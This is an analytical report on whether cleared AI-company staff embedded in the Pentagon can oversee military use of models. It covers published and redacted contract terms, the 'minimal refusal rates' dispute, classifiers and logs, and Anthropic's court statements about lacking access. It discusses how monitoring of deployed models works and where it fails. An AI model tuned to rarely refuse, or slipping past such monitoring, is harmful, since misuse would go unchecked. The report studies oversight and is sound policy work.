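# Can embedded vendor staff meaningfully oversee government use of AI models?

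## What are embedded vendor staff, and what would count as oversight?

Embedded vendor staff are employees of an AI company who work inside a government body that uses the company's model. Software firms have long stationed engineers, known in the industry as forward-deployed engineers, with large customers to install, adapt and maintain their products. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented such staff as a safeguard as well, having just agreed to put its models on classified networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025). OpenAI's announcement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), lists four protections against uses the company rejects: OpenAI keeps control of its technical safeguards, the models run only in the cloud, the contract sets limits, and "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop".

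"Cleared" means that the government has vetted these people and found them eligible to see secrets, but "in the loop" has no settled meaning. The announcement mentions engineers who will help the government, and safety and alignment researchers (people who study how to make models behave as intended) who will help improve the systems over time. It does not specify whether any of them reads what soldiers ask the model, approves a use beforehand or can halt one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the engineers would help ensure the models' safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Under the contract, part of which became public through the lawsuit behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the engineers help government employees install and use the system. Someone could do that job well without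 overseeing anything. The question is therefore whether these employees, from their position, could find out that the government was misusing the model and do something about it.

### How a model reaches a classified network

The US government classifies secrets at three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, as the German broadcaster DW explains in its report on the Pentagon's AI deals. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems similarly. Impact Level 6 systems hold data up to secret, and Impact Level 7 systems hold more tightly restricted material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). These networks are separate from the public internet, so soldiers cannot log in to a company's ordinary service from them. Somebody has to install a copy of the model on machines inside the network.

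The host owns those machines. It may be a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft and need not be the firm that built the model. The operator runs the model day to day and maintains its safety stack, meaning the technical safeguards around it: refusals trained into the model, logs, any human review, and classifiers, which are smaller models that flag or block certain kinds of requests or answers. OpenAI says it operates its own safety stack and will not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field. Other arrangements leave the vendor with much less to do. Anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can run it without its maker. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that the Pentagon also uses some open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron.

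Another company's software often sits between the model and the person using it. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced its first large AI contracts, it said that staff would also get models inside platforms they already had, such as Maven Smart System. The military uses Maven, made by the software firm Palantir, for intelligence and targeting. When an analyst types a question into such a platform, the platform may add documents from the Pentagon's own stores before sending everything to a model on the host's machines. Classifiers check the input and output, and the answer returns to the analyst, who may act on it, ignore it, or paste it into a briefing that no vendor sees.

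An embedded engineer could work at almost any point on this path. One might work with the operators and monitor whether the service is running, while another helps a unit connect the model to its files. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon send the company's engineers as far forward as the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US forces in a given region or for a given function. Even there, working near an analyst doesn't mean seeing the analyst's screen. A vendor with several layers between itself and the user may know very little about how its model is used. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

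A security clearance only partly closes this gap. It makes a person eligible to see secrets up to a given level, but a separate rule, need-to-know, limits that person to the secrets a given task requires. The most sensitive work is divided into compartments, which are open only to people the government has admitted by name. An engineer with a top secret clearance who hasn't been admitted to a compartment has no access to the work inside it.

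### From four prototypes to eight suppliers

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) each won an award of up to $200 million to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over the terms of follow-up deals for classified networks, where Anthropic's model Claude was already in use inside Maven. The Pentagon wanted the contracts to permit any lawful use, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained of "considerable gray area" around both and called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's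 products, and the Pentagon moved against the company as a security risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal label, a supply-chain risk designation, is a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Judges have disagreed about the designation, and an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, a few days after xAI, and announced extra wording on domestic surveillance on 2 March.

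On 1 May the Pentagon named seven more suppliers, and it added Oracle within hours, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The final list, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, includes model developers (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Reflection) and companies better known for clouds or chips (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Nvidia). The stated purpose is "lawful operational use". The Pentagon had told Congress nothing else about the contracts' substance by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to demand the full text. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed six months to move classified work off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In mid-March US forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need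 more than a month even to begin the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A senior official estimated that about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A month later Palantir's technology chief said that the replacement was complete and that people who build applications for the Pentagon now choose from several vendors' models. An OpenAI engineer at a headquarters can therefore observe, at most, the part of the work there that uses OpenAI's models.

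### Five conditions for oversight

Presence, a clearance and good intentions do not add up to oversight. Someone who oversees a use of a model must be able to:

1. see the use;
2. recognise it as misuse;
3. stop it, or have it stopped;
4. report it to someone able to act;
5. do all this without depending on the party overseen.

Nothing in the list is specific to AI. It would apply equally well to a corporate monitor, an outsider who enters an organisation under a court order or settlement to check that it meets its obligations.

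The second condition depends on what counts as misuse, which here means any use that breaks the law or the limits in the contract. A use can be legal and still break the contract. AI companies use the term "red lines" for uses they say they will not allow, and OpenAI's include directing autonomous weapons. Yet Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. An employee who knew the law but not her company's contract could watch such a use and see nothing wrong with it. If the company had announced a red line but left it out of the contract, she would have little to enforce.

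The fifth condition, independence, affects all the others. Overseers may depend on the people they oversee for a desk, access to the logs, the facts that explain a request, or next year's contract. Dependence can also develop more slowly, through what scholars of regulation call capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they work beside and stop noticing what an outsider would notice.

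OpenAI claims that its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is true, the set-up meets the first two conditions and part of the fifth, but verification alone doesn't determine what happens after a breach is found. OpenAI says in the announcement that it could terminate the contract, but that decision would fall to the company's executives, who would first have to hear about the breach.

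An invented case shows how the conditions fit together. An analyst at a military headquarters has a file of location data that the Pentagon bought from a commercial broker. Each row gives a code for one phone, a position and a time. She asks a model to find every phone that was near a certain street corner on a certain afternoon, and then to work out where each one is kept at night. This is ordinary protective work if the corner is outside an American base abroad and she is looking for people who have been scouting the gate. But if the corner is in an American city and a demonstration passed by that afternoon, she is compiling the home addresses of protesters. The wording that OpenAI published on 2 March rules out the deliberate tracking of Americans, expressly including tracking with purchased data. The setting is realistic enough, since Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires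 vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. In her letter, she asks whether it buys location data and whether it uses AI to analyse what it buys.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer works down the corridor, and the corner is in the American city. If her job is to keep the connection running and she has no access to requests, she cannot oversee the search, however alert and brave she is. If she does see the request, she finds codes and coordinates, with no names and no mention of a demonstration. The reason for the search is in a compartment she has no access to. The request looks exactly like the one for the protective search, so she lets it pass.

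Even if she works out what it is, she may have no power to block it, or the analyst may respond to a block by switching to another available company's model. If the block holds, she still has to tell someone. But what she knows is classified, and her managers in San Francisco may have no right to hear it, in which case the company cannot invoke its contract and the next shift can try again in different words. Even if she can do all of this, she may be able to only because the head of the analyst's section lets her read the logs. He can withdraw that permission after her first complaint, and she knows this before she makes it.

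The engineer could therefore be good at most of the steps and still often fail overall. If she had an 80% chance of success at each of the first four steps, and the chances were independent, she would get through all four only about 40% of the time.

### Rogue users and orders from above

Much depends on who wanted the list of addresses. The analyst may have wanted it for herself, for example to find out where a former husband lives. In that case her agency would want to catch her, so it would give the engineer the logs, explain what her proper work was, cut off her account on request and welcome the report. The engineer's dependence on the agency does little harm here, because both want the same thing.

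Suppose instead that the agency's leaders ordered the search, their lawyers wrote a memorandum finding it lawful, and their security office put the project in a compartment. The engineer now needs access, context, a way to halt the work and somebody to hear her complaint, but inside the agency the leaders and their subordinates control all of these. The leaders would also deny any misuse, first by citing the grey area that the official described to Axios. An engineer who objected would be disputing the agency's reading of the law on the basis of her own reading of a contract.

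Real cases can fall in between. A colonel might order the search and hide it from Washington. The engineer's local hosts would then obstruct her, while the leadership would take her side if she could reach it. Her oversight depends on whether the people who control what she needs support the misuse.

The two kinds of case also differ in how much an outsider could add. An agency that wants to catch rogue users already has audit logs, security officers and an inspector general, and a vendor's engineer is one more person watching. Those internal tools are weakest against misuse that the leadership has ordered, so that is where an outsider could matter most. The companies' red lines are also chiefly about this kind of misuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned what the institution could do as a matter of policy, rather than what a lone analyst might do. If embedded staff turned out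 to be good at catching rogue users, that would be welcome, but it would be very little evidence that they could hold the Pentagon to a limit its leaders wanted to cross.

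## What do the known contracts let embedded staff do?

An engineer who objects to something an agency's leaders have ordered needs a text to cite, and her employer's contract is the obvious one. No AI company's contract for classified work is public in full. OpenAI has published a few clauses, a lawsuit has forced the release of several hundred heavily redacted pages, and the rest comes from press reports, some of which rely on a single anonymous source. The source matters because the Pentagon is bound by a signed clause but not by a company's blog post about it.

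In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ruled out restrictions on use beyond those in statutes and planned to put "any lawful use" into its contracts (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). Under that wording alone, embedded staff would have only the law to enforce, which the Pentagon has its own lawyers to interpret. Any further authority has to come from an exception that a company negotiated.

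### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI quoted two paragraphs of the contract when it announced its deal. The first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It treats other high-stakes decisions in much the same way. The second paragraph, on intelligence work, requires the Pentagon to respect the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), several surveillance laws and its own directives. It also prohibits using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

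These limits mostly refer to rules that the government writes. The directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is the Pentagon's own, and loosening it might also loosen the limit in the contract. OpenAI denies this, saying the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that almost all the legal opinions on this point went against OpenAI, although the weapons directive may be an exception because the contract cites it by date. An engineer who suspected a breach might first have to work out which version of the rules applied.

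After a public backlash, OpenAI announced two more sentences for its Pentagon agreement on 2 March. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the other, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that neither side had formally signed the new language a day later. OpenAI has since told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all its red lines, but it didn't supply the text.

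The additions are still open to argument. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, read them as an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would. (Carson co-founded a political group that gets part of its money from Anthropic.) He argued that "surveillance" in the main surveillance statute means intercepting communications, so searching location data that the Pentagon has bought would count only as data analysis. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, which would exclude a single search. One of his examples was a request for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March.

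That is very close to the first thing the analyst in the invented case requested. Her second request, for where each phone spends the night, looks more like tracking, though a determined lawyer could presumably call it one more search. Carson also thought that the new wording, if both sides applied it in good faith, would improve on current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans. But an embedded engineer may give the clause its ordinary reading while the agency's lawyer gives it Carson's, and the published clauses don't specify who decides between them. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that Altman told employees Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

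The Pentagon's reasons for accepting these terms are also unclear. The administration had described Anthropic's limits as an attempt to seize a veto over military operations, and Tech Policy Press asked how the same limits, with stronger enforcement, could have become acceptable so soon afterwards. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, gave The Intercept two possible explanations: either OpenAI knows that its red lines are weak, or OpenAI and the Pentagon understand the contract differently. The second would be especially awkward for embedded staff, who would be applying OpenAI's interpretation in offices where nobody else shared it.

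Some of what OpenAI announced is not in the quoted clauses. The company said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Altman said that serving them would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Carson said he did not believe the contract contained a provision excluding them. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, identified a separate $3.5 million OpenAI deal with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch that was already active when OpenAI made its statement on 2 March. It is not known whether the red lines or the embedded engineers extend to that deal.

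Embedded staff are not mentioned in the two paragraphs or the two later sentences. In the announcement, they appear only in OpenAI's own description of the deal, where the company calls them an "additional assurance". OpenAI bases its claim that it can "independently verify" its red lines on how it deploys the model, including classifiers that it runs and updates. So even by the company's account, verification relies mainly on software, with the staff as a supplement.

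### What the lawsuit brought out

Embedded engineers appear in a contract document that The Intercept obtained through its freedom of information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, most of them about the prototype contracts of July 2025 and later changes to them. The only contract in the set that reflects deployment on classified networks is OpenAI's, in a version dated 27 February 2026.

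Under that amendment, the engineers help government employees install and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands and the headquarters beneath them. This is the strongest available evidence of what OpenAI's embedded staff are for, and it describes a support job. It doesn't rule out other duties, because the government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

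That section's heading alone doesn't show who oversees whom. The section might give OpenAI's staff the right to read logs, or a duty to report what they find in them. According to thezvi, the Pentagon proposed a clause in its talks with Anthropic under which the Pentagon itself would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system. If OpenAI's section is similar, it gives the company's employees no authority. The published clauses refer to "well-established safety and oversight protocols" without making clear whose protocols these are. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for other redactions in the set, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI could publish the section if it wanted to.

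None of the released papers on Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that the companies have no oversight terms. When The Intercept published its findings, the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, and a prototype contract is an unlikely place for terms on supervising classified use.

The 2025 contracts also called for engineers and policy experts from all four firms to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies would brief officials on their models, forecast risks and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google was to run seminars on responsible use. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. The stated purpose of these briefings was to help the companies develop and apply their technology, but they could also help engineers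 recognise misuse by teaching them more about what normal work looks like.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She was talking about the risk forecasts, but embedded employees have a similar conflict, because reporting that a customer is misusing the model also means reporting that one of their employer's most prominent contracts has gone wrong.

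### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Another document from the lawsuit is a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, which may not be the final contract. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* made the clause public. If this version were final, company engineers refining a model to that specification would be removing obstacles to what the customer asks for, which conflicts with an oversight role.

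OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny having agreed to the phrase. Nate Evans, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the document appeared to be a draft the Pentagon had proposed, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. It had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government both signed a version of P00003 on 6 February. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final one, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct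 one would follow, but gave no date. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

OpenAI's account could well be true. Officials sometimes release the wrong draft, and a company serious about keeping control of its safeguards would have struck out this phrase. But the amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, and everything under it is redacted. The Pentagon's denial also concerns only one phrase, so it would be accurate even if the contract required much the same thing in other words. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI, but not of what OpenAI's staff are now working on.

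### Google and xAI

Google made its deal for classified work in the spring of 2026. The Information, a technology news outlet, made the terms public, relying on one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google then confirmed that it had signed, according to a later Next Web article. The deal lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models through an API, and the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".

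Two reported terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon would leave embedded staff with very little means of oversight. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, made both points publicly. His post lends some support to the reported terms, though he may have taken them from the same news story.

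The veto clause covers only lawful decisions, so its wording leaves an employee free to object to an unlawful one. Objecting would help only if someone other than the Pentagon decided what was lawful.

Under Google's contract, as quoted by The Next Web, the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues that such phrasing has no legal force, according to The Decoder, which would mean the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. If Bullock is right, a Google employee might see the Pentagon use the system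 in a way that Google has publicly rejected but its contract allows. She would have no misuse to report unless the use also broke the law.

Far less is known about xAI's contract. The Next Web reported that xAI signed "without apparent restrictions". Fortune described the terms that OpenAI and xAI accepted as similar to Google's, but Axios reported that Google's contract is more permissive than OpenAI's. xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions. Its model Grok is nonetheless in use on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, under terms the public knows almost nothing about. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven users had found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Anthropic's model.

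### Anthropic's earlier arrangement

The fullest description of embedded staff checking on use concerns Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since dropped. It comes from thezvi, who drew on public and private sources and warned that the private ones could be mistaken. By this account, Anthropic's 2025 contract expressly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the chain of decisions. The version of Claude built for classified networks was trained to refuse some requests, and it had classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later analysis. Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers helped set up the system and could monitor queries.

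A right to monitor queries would largely meet the first condition for oversight, seeing the use. But thezvi did not know whether the contract gave the engineers that right or the Pentagon merely let them monitor queries, in which case it could stop them at any time without breaching the contract. Warren (2026) also describes the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as ones to which the Pentagon had previously agreed, which supports that part of thezvi's account, but she does not mention the engineers. Whatever the engineers could monitor did not enable Amodei to answer Bloomberg's question about the air strike. Anthropic's models also reached the Pentagon through a contract with Palantir, under which the engineers' access may have been different.

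The negotiations that failed in February covered, among other things, assurances about the engineers and the safeguards. According to thezvi, both sides believed that a contract for "all lawful use" would make it illegal for the company to design safeguards that refused lawful and otherwise safe requests, unless the contract made an exception. That would explain why they fought so hard over the wording. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. If the belief is correct, that discretion may cover only the exceptions written into its contract. thezvi cautions that the belief may be wrong, and OpenAI seems to expect the Pentagon to accept its model's refusals.

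The table compares the four companies. "Contract" marks wording that a company or the government has released, "company" marks a company's own description, and "reported" marks accounts by journalists and commentators.

| Company | Stated limits | Control of safeguards | Embedded staff | Oversight clause | Right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Contract: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Company: further wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans | Company: OpenAI has full discretion | Contract: engineers help government employees install and use the system | Contract: a section exists, entirely redacted | Company: can terminate after a breach. Power to halt a single use unknown |
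| Google | Reported: "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reported: Google adjusts settings at the government's request | Unknown | Unknown; none in the papers released so far | Reported: no veto over lawful decisions |
| xAI | Reported: none apparent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; none in the papers released so far | Unknown |
| Anthropic (earlier terms) | Reported: no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons without a human in the chain | Reported: Anthropic supplied refusals and classifiers. Contractual right unknown | Reported: engineers helped with deployment and could monitor queries | Unknown | Unknown |

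### Helping the customer and checking the customer

The released contract text requires OpenAI's engineers to help the customer. No public document describes a duty to check the customer, though the redacted passages may contain one. The safety researchers seem better suited to that role than the engineers, but OpenAI says only that the researchers will be in the loop and help improve its systems over time. OpenAI also expects to join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. The announcement describes the group as a forum for dialogue on capabilities, privacy and national security, and does not give it a role in investigating complaints.

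One person can do some of both jobs, helping users and checking on them. Engineers who support software often need to look at what users typed to find out why something failed, so they may come across misuse that no one asked them to look for. The two jobs conflict when a safeguard works. Suppose a classifier blocks the analyst's search for the phones near the demonstration, and the analyst asks the OpenAI engineer what went wrong. An engineer whose job is to help government employees use the system would have a fault to fix, while one whose job is to check on them would have a reason to ask what the search was for. The engineer can't easily satisfy the analyst as a helper while also checking on her, and helping is the job that the released text assigns to the engineer.

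*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Transportation Command, the combatant command that moves American troops and cargo around the world, placed data scientists and engineers beside its operators on the operations floor during the war with Iran. They were apparently not vendor staff, since they came from the command's own analysis centre and Vincent does not describe any of them as company employees.

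Before the war they had worked in a different building and received requests by email. On the operations floor they could see the screens that showed forces moving and attacks taking place. Operators brought them problems, and their chief, Ryan Samuelson, wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all inside Maven. One app picked out the State Department cables that might affect the command's work. Another gave the commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people several hours.

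An overseer would clearly benefit from sitting there, because they would learn what the operators were trying to do as well as what they typed. But the embeds were there to build, by the next day, what the operators asked for. Samuelson presented the arrangement as a way of making decisions faster, and all the tasks he described served that purpose. The engineers whom OpenAI can send to combatant commands under the February amendment might do very similar work. They would see a good deal of the operation and have strong reasons to keep the people around them happy.

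### Warren's request for the contracts

Warren asked the Pentagon for the missing text in her letter to Hegseth of 6 July 2026. She requested the full contractual language agreed with each of the eight companies and any changes proposed during the negotiations. She asked whether all eight had the same terms, whether OpenAI's wording had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether the Pentagon had offered anyone narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She also asked about the safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, and whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons.

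She did not mention embedded staff in her questions, but a full answer would have included the System Oversight section of OpenAI's contract. She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. No public reply is known. More than a month after the deadline, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the other companies' classified-network agreements.

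## What can embedded staff see of how a model is used?

The published contract terms don't specify whether OpenAI's engineers may read what the Pentagon's analysts ask its model. The design of these systems offers some evidence, because it determines which records exist and whose machines hold them. More comes from sworn statements that Anthropic and the Pentagon made in 2026 about how much Anthropic could see of Claude on military networks, after the Pentagon claimed the company could sabotage it.

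### One request, from the screen to the decision

The analyst with the file of phone locations might work in a platform such as Maven. When she types a sentence and selects the file, the platform will normally record her account, the time and what she typed. The agency controls that record, perhaps jointly with the platform's maker, and the company that built the model has no automatic access to it.

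The platform then composes the request the model receives, including standing instructions and rows from the file. It may leave out her name, which the model doesn't need. It may also split the job into separate requests, and a model working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps without waiting for a person, can turn her one sentence into dozens of them, each containing only a fragment of the job.

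The operator of the machines that run the model will record how many of these requests arrive, how long each takes and which ones fail. An engineer can keep the service running for months on those figures alone. Storing the text of requests and answers is a separate choice, and some customers insist on zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy. A classifier may also score the text for risk as it passes through, and the operator can keep the score after discarding the text.

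The model may answer with a list of phones, or it may write a short program that searches the whole file. If it writes a program, the agency's database runs the search, and the results don't have to pass through the model. Any record of what the analyst then decides goes into the agency's own files. A complete log of requests to the model and its answers could therefore omit both the reason for the search and its outcome.

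### Whose machines hold the record

In an ordinary commercial service, the vendor runs the machines, so it can store and read requests unless it has promised not to. The commercial version of Claude works this way. Its safeguards detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits largely in the company's favour.

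OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon too. If that is right, the classifiers' results sit on a classified network, where OpenAI's uncleared employees cannot read them. Only the cleared staff could then look at a flagged request for the company, which would make them more important than OpenAI's phrase "additional assurance" suggests. But OpenAI has not said publicly whether the system keeps the text of requests or whether its staff may open it. Amodei, a rival who had just lost the business, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, but his opinion is not evidence about who can read the logs.

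A vendor can see less of how its model is used when another company hosts it on a closed network. Anthropic made a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and the Pentagon began using it in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ended with supplying the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new model before use. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests; it only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Once Claude Gov was running, a monitoring safeguard recorded risk scores for prompts (the text that users or their software send to a model). Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything.

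When a model runs inside another firm's product, that firm sits between the vendor and the user. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform approved for data up to the secret level. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Even a vendor with full access to its own model's log would see only what such a platform sent. An application could also send one step of a task to Grok and the next to ChatGPT. An engineer from either vendor could then read all of her employer's records without learning what the whole task was for.

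| Arrangement | Who holds the requests | What the model's maker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor runs the service | The vendor, unless it has agreed to keep nothing | Requests, answers and classifier results |
| Another company hosts the model on a closed network | The government and its host | Whatever the government allows. For Claude Gov, neither prompts nor risk scores |
| Model runs inside another firm's product | The government, its host and perhaps the product's maker | At most, the requests that the product passes on |

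Real deployments mix these arrangements. The Pentagon's use of Claude combined the second and third rows. OpenAI claims to have the control described in the first row, but on a network of the kind described in the second.

Vendors also hear about use when something goes wrong. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. An embedded engineer will see many such problems, since fixing them is her job. But they give her a skewed sample of how the model is used, because users don't complain when a misuse runs smoothly.

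### Could Anthropic's engineers read the queries?

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, stated in a court filing that the company could not access the prompts or other data that military users entered, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic could supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider approved. This differs greatly from thezvi's account, in which Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries and its classifiers could block them.

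Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, quotes statements that the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once the military is using a model through a partner's platform. (A probe is a detector that reads the model's internal activity rather than its text.) Anthropic also lacked "direct visibility into how the model is being used" and could not enforce its usage policy, so the policy was only a promise by the customer. Anthropic faced these limits even though the Pentagon had granted top secret clearances for its facilities and personnel after 18 months of vetting.

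Anthropic had a motive to play down its access. The Pentagon's case for designating it a supply-chain risk rested at first on the fear that the company could access a running model, so Anthropic's defence was stronger if it could see and control less. Its account is credible because the Pentagon was well placed to refute it and did not. The Pentagon controlled the systems, knew who could log in to them, and would have gained a great deal from showing that Anthropic could. Yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government had "backed away" from its claim of backdoor access. The court found that the government had not rebutted evidence that Anthropic had no technical means of accessing or controlling a deployed model, and added that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts.

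The Pentagon later won on appeal, apparently without reviving that claim. The court held that weighing the risks of a new technology fell within Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough. Neither reason depends on Anthropic having had any access.

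Thezvi's account of what Anthropic's staff could see may be compatible with the sworn ones. In the appeals case, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, submitted a declaration on how Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and the dispute over it extended to "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic replied that any such engineers would get access only from the Pentagon and would work at its direction and under its oversight. So an engineer helping a unit with Claude might well have seen queries on a Pentagon screen, with the Pentagon's permission, while the company itself saw none. Or thezvi's private sources may simply have been wrong. Either way, the Pentagon could withdraw any view of use that Anthropic's staff had. The accounts do conflict on the blocking of requests, unless thezvi's sources were thinking of the refusals trained into the model, and the court's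 finding is the better evidence.

The litigation also shows that the Pentagon has treated vendor access as a threat. Michael's memorandum warned of operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible backdoors. The Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change the systems on their own. Its complaint was about tampering, and reading logs gives a vendor much less power than altering a model. Still, the Pentagon would find it easier to accept a few cleared vendor staff working inside on its terms than a standing connection to a classified system's logs, partly because the staff would give the vendor less access.

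### The Minab strike and the Maduro raid

The air strike that Bloomberg asked Amodei about hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part. That fits the sworn statements, since a company that cannot read prompts has no way to check. The Intercept notes a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's services in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The report gave Amodei good reason to think that the military was using Claude to help choose targets, but whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike remains unestablished.

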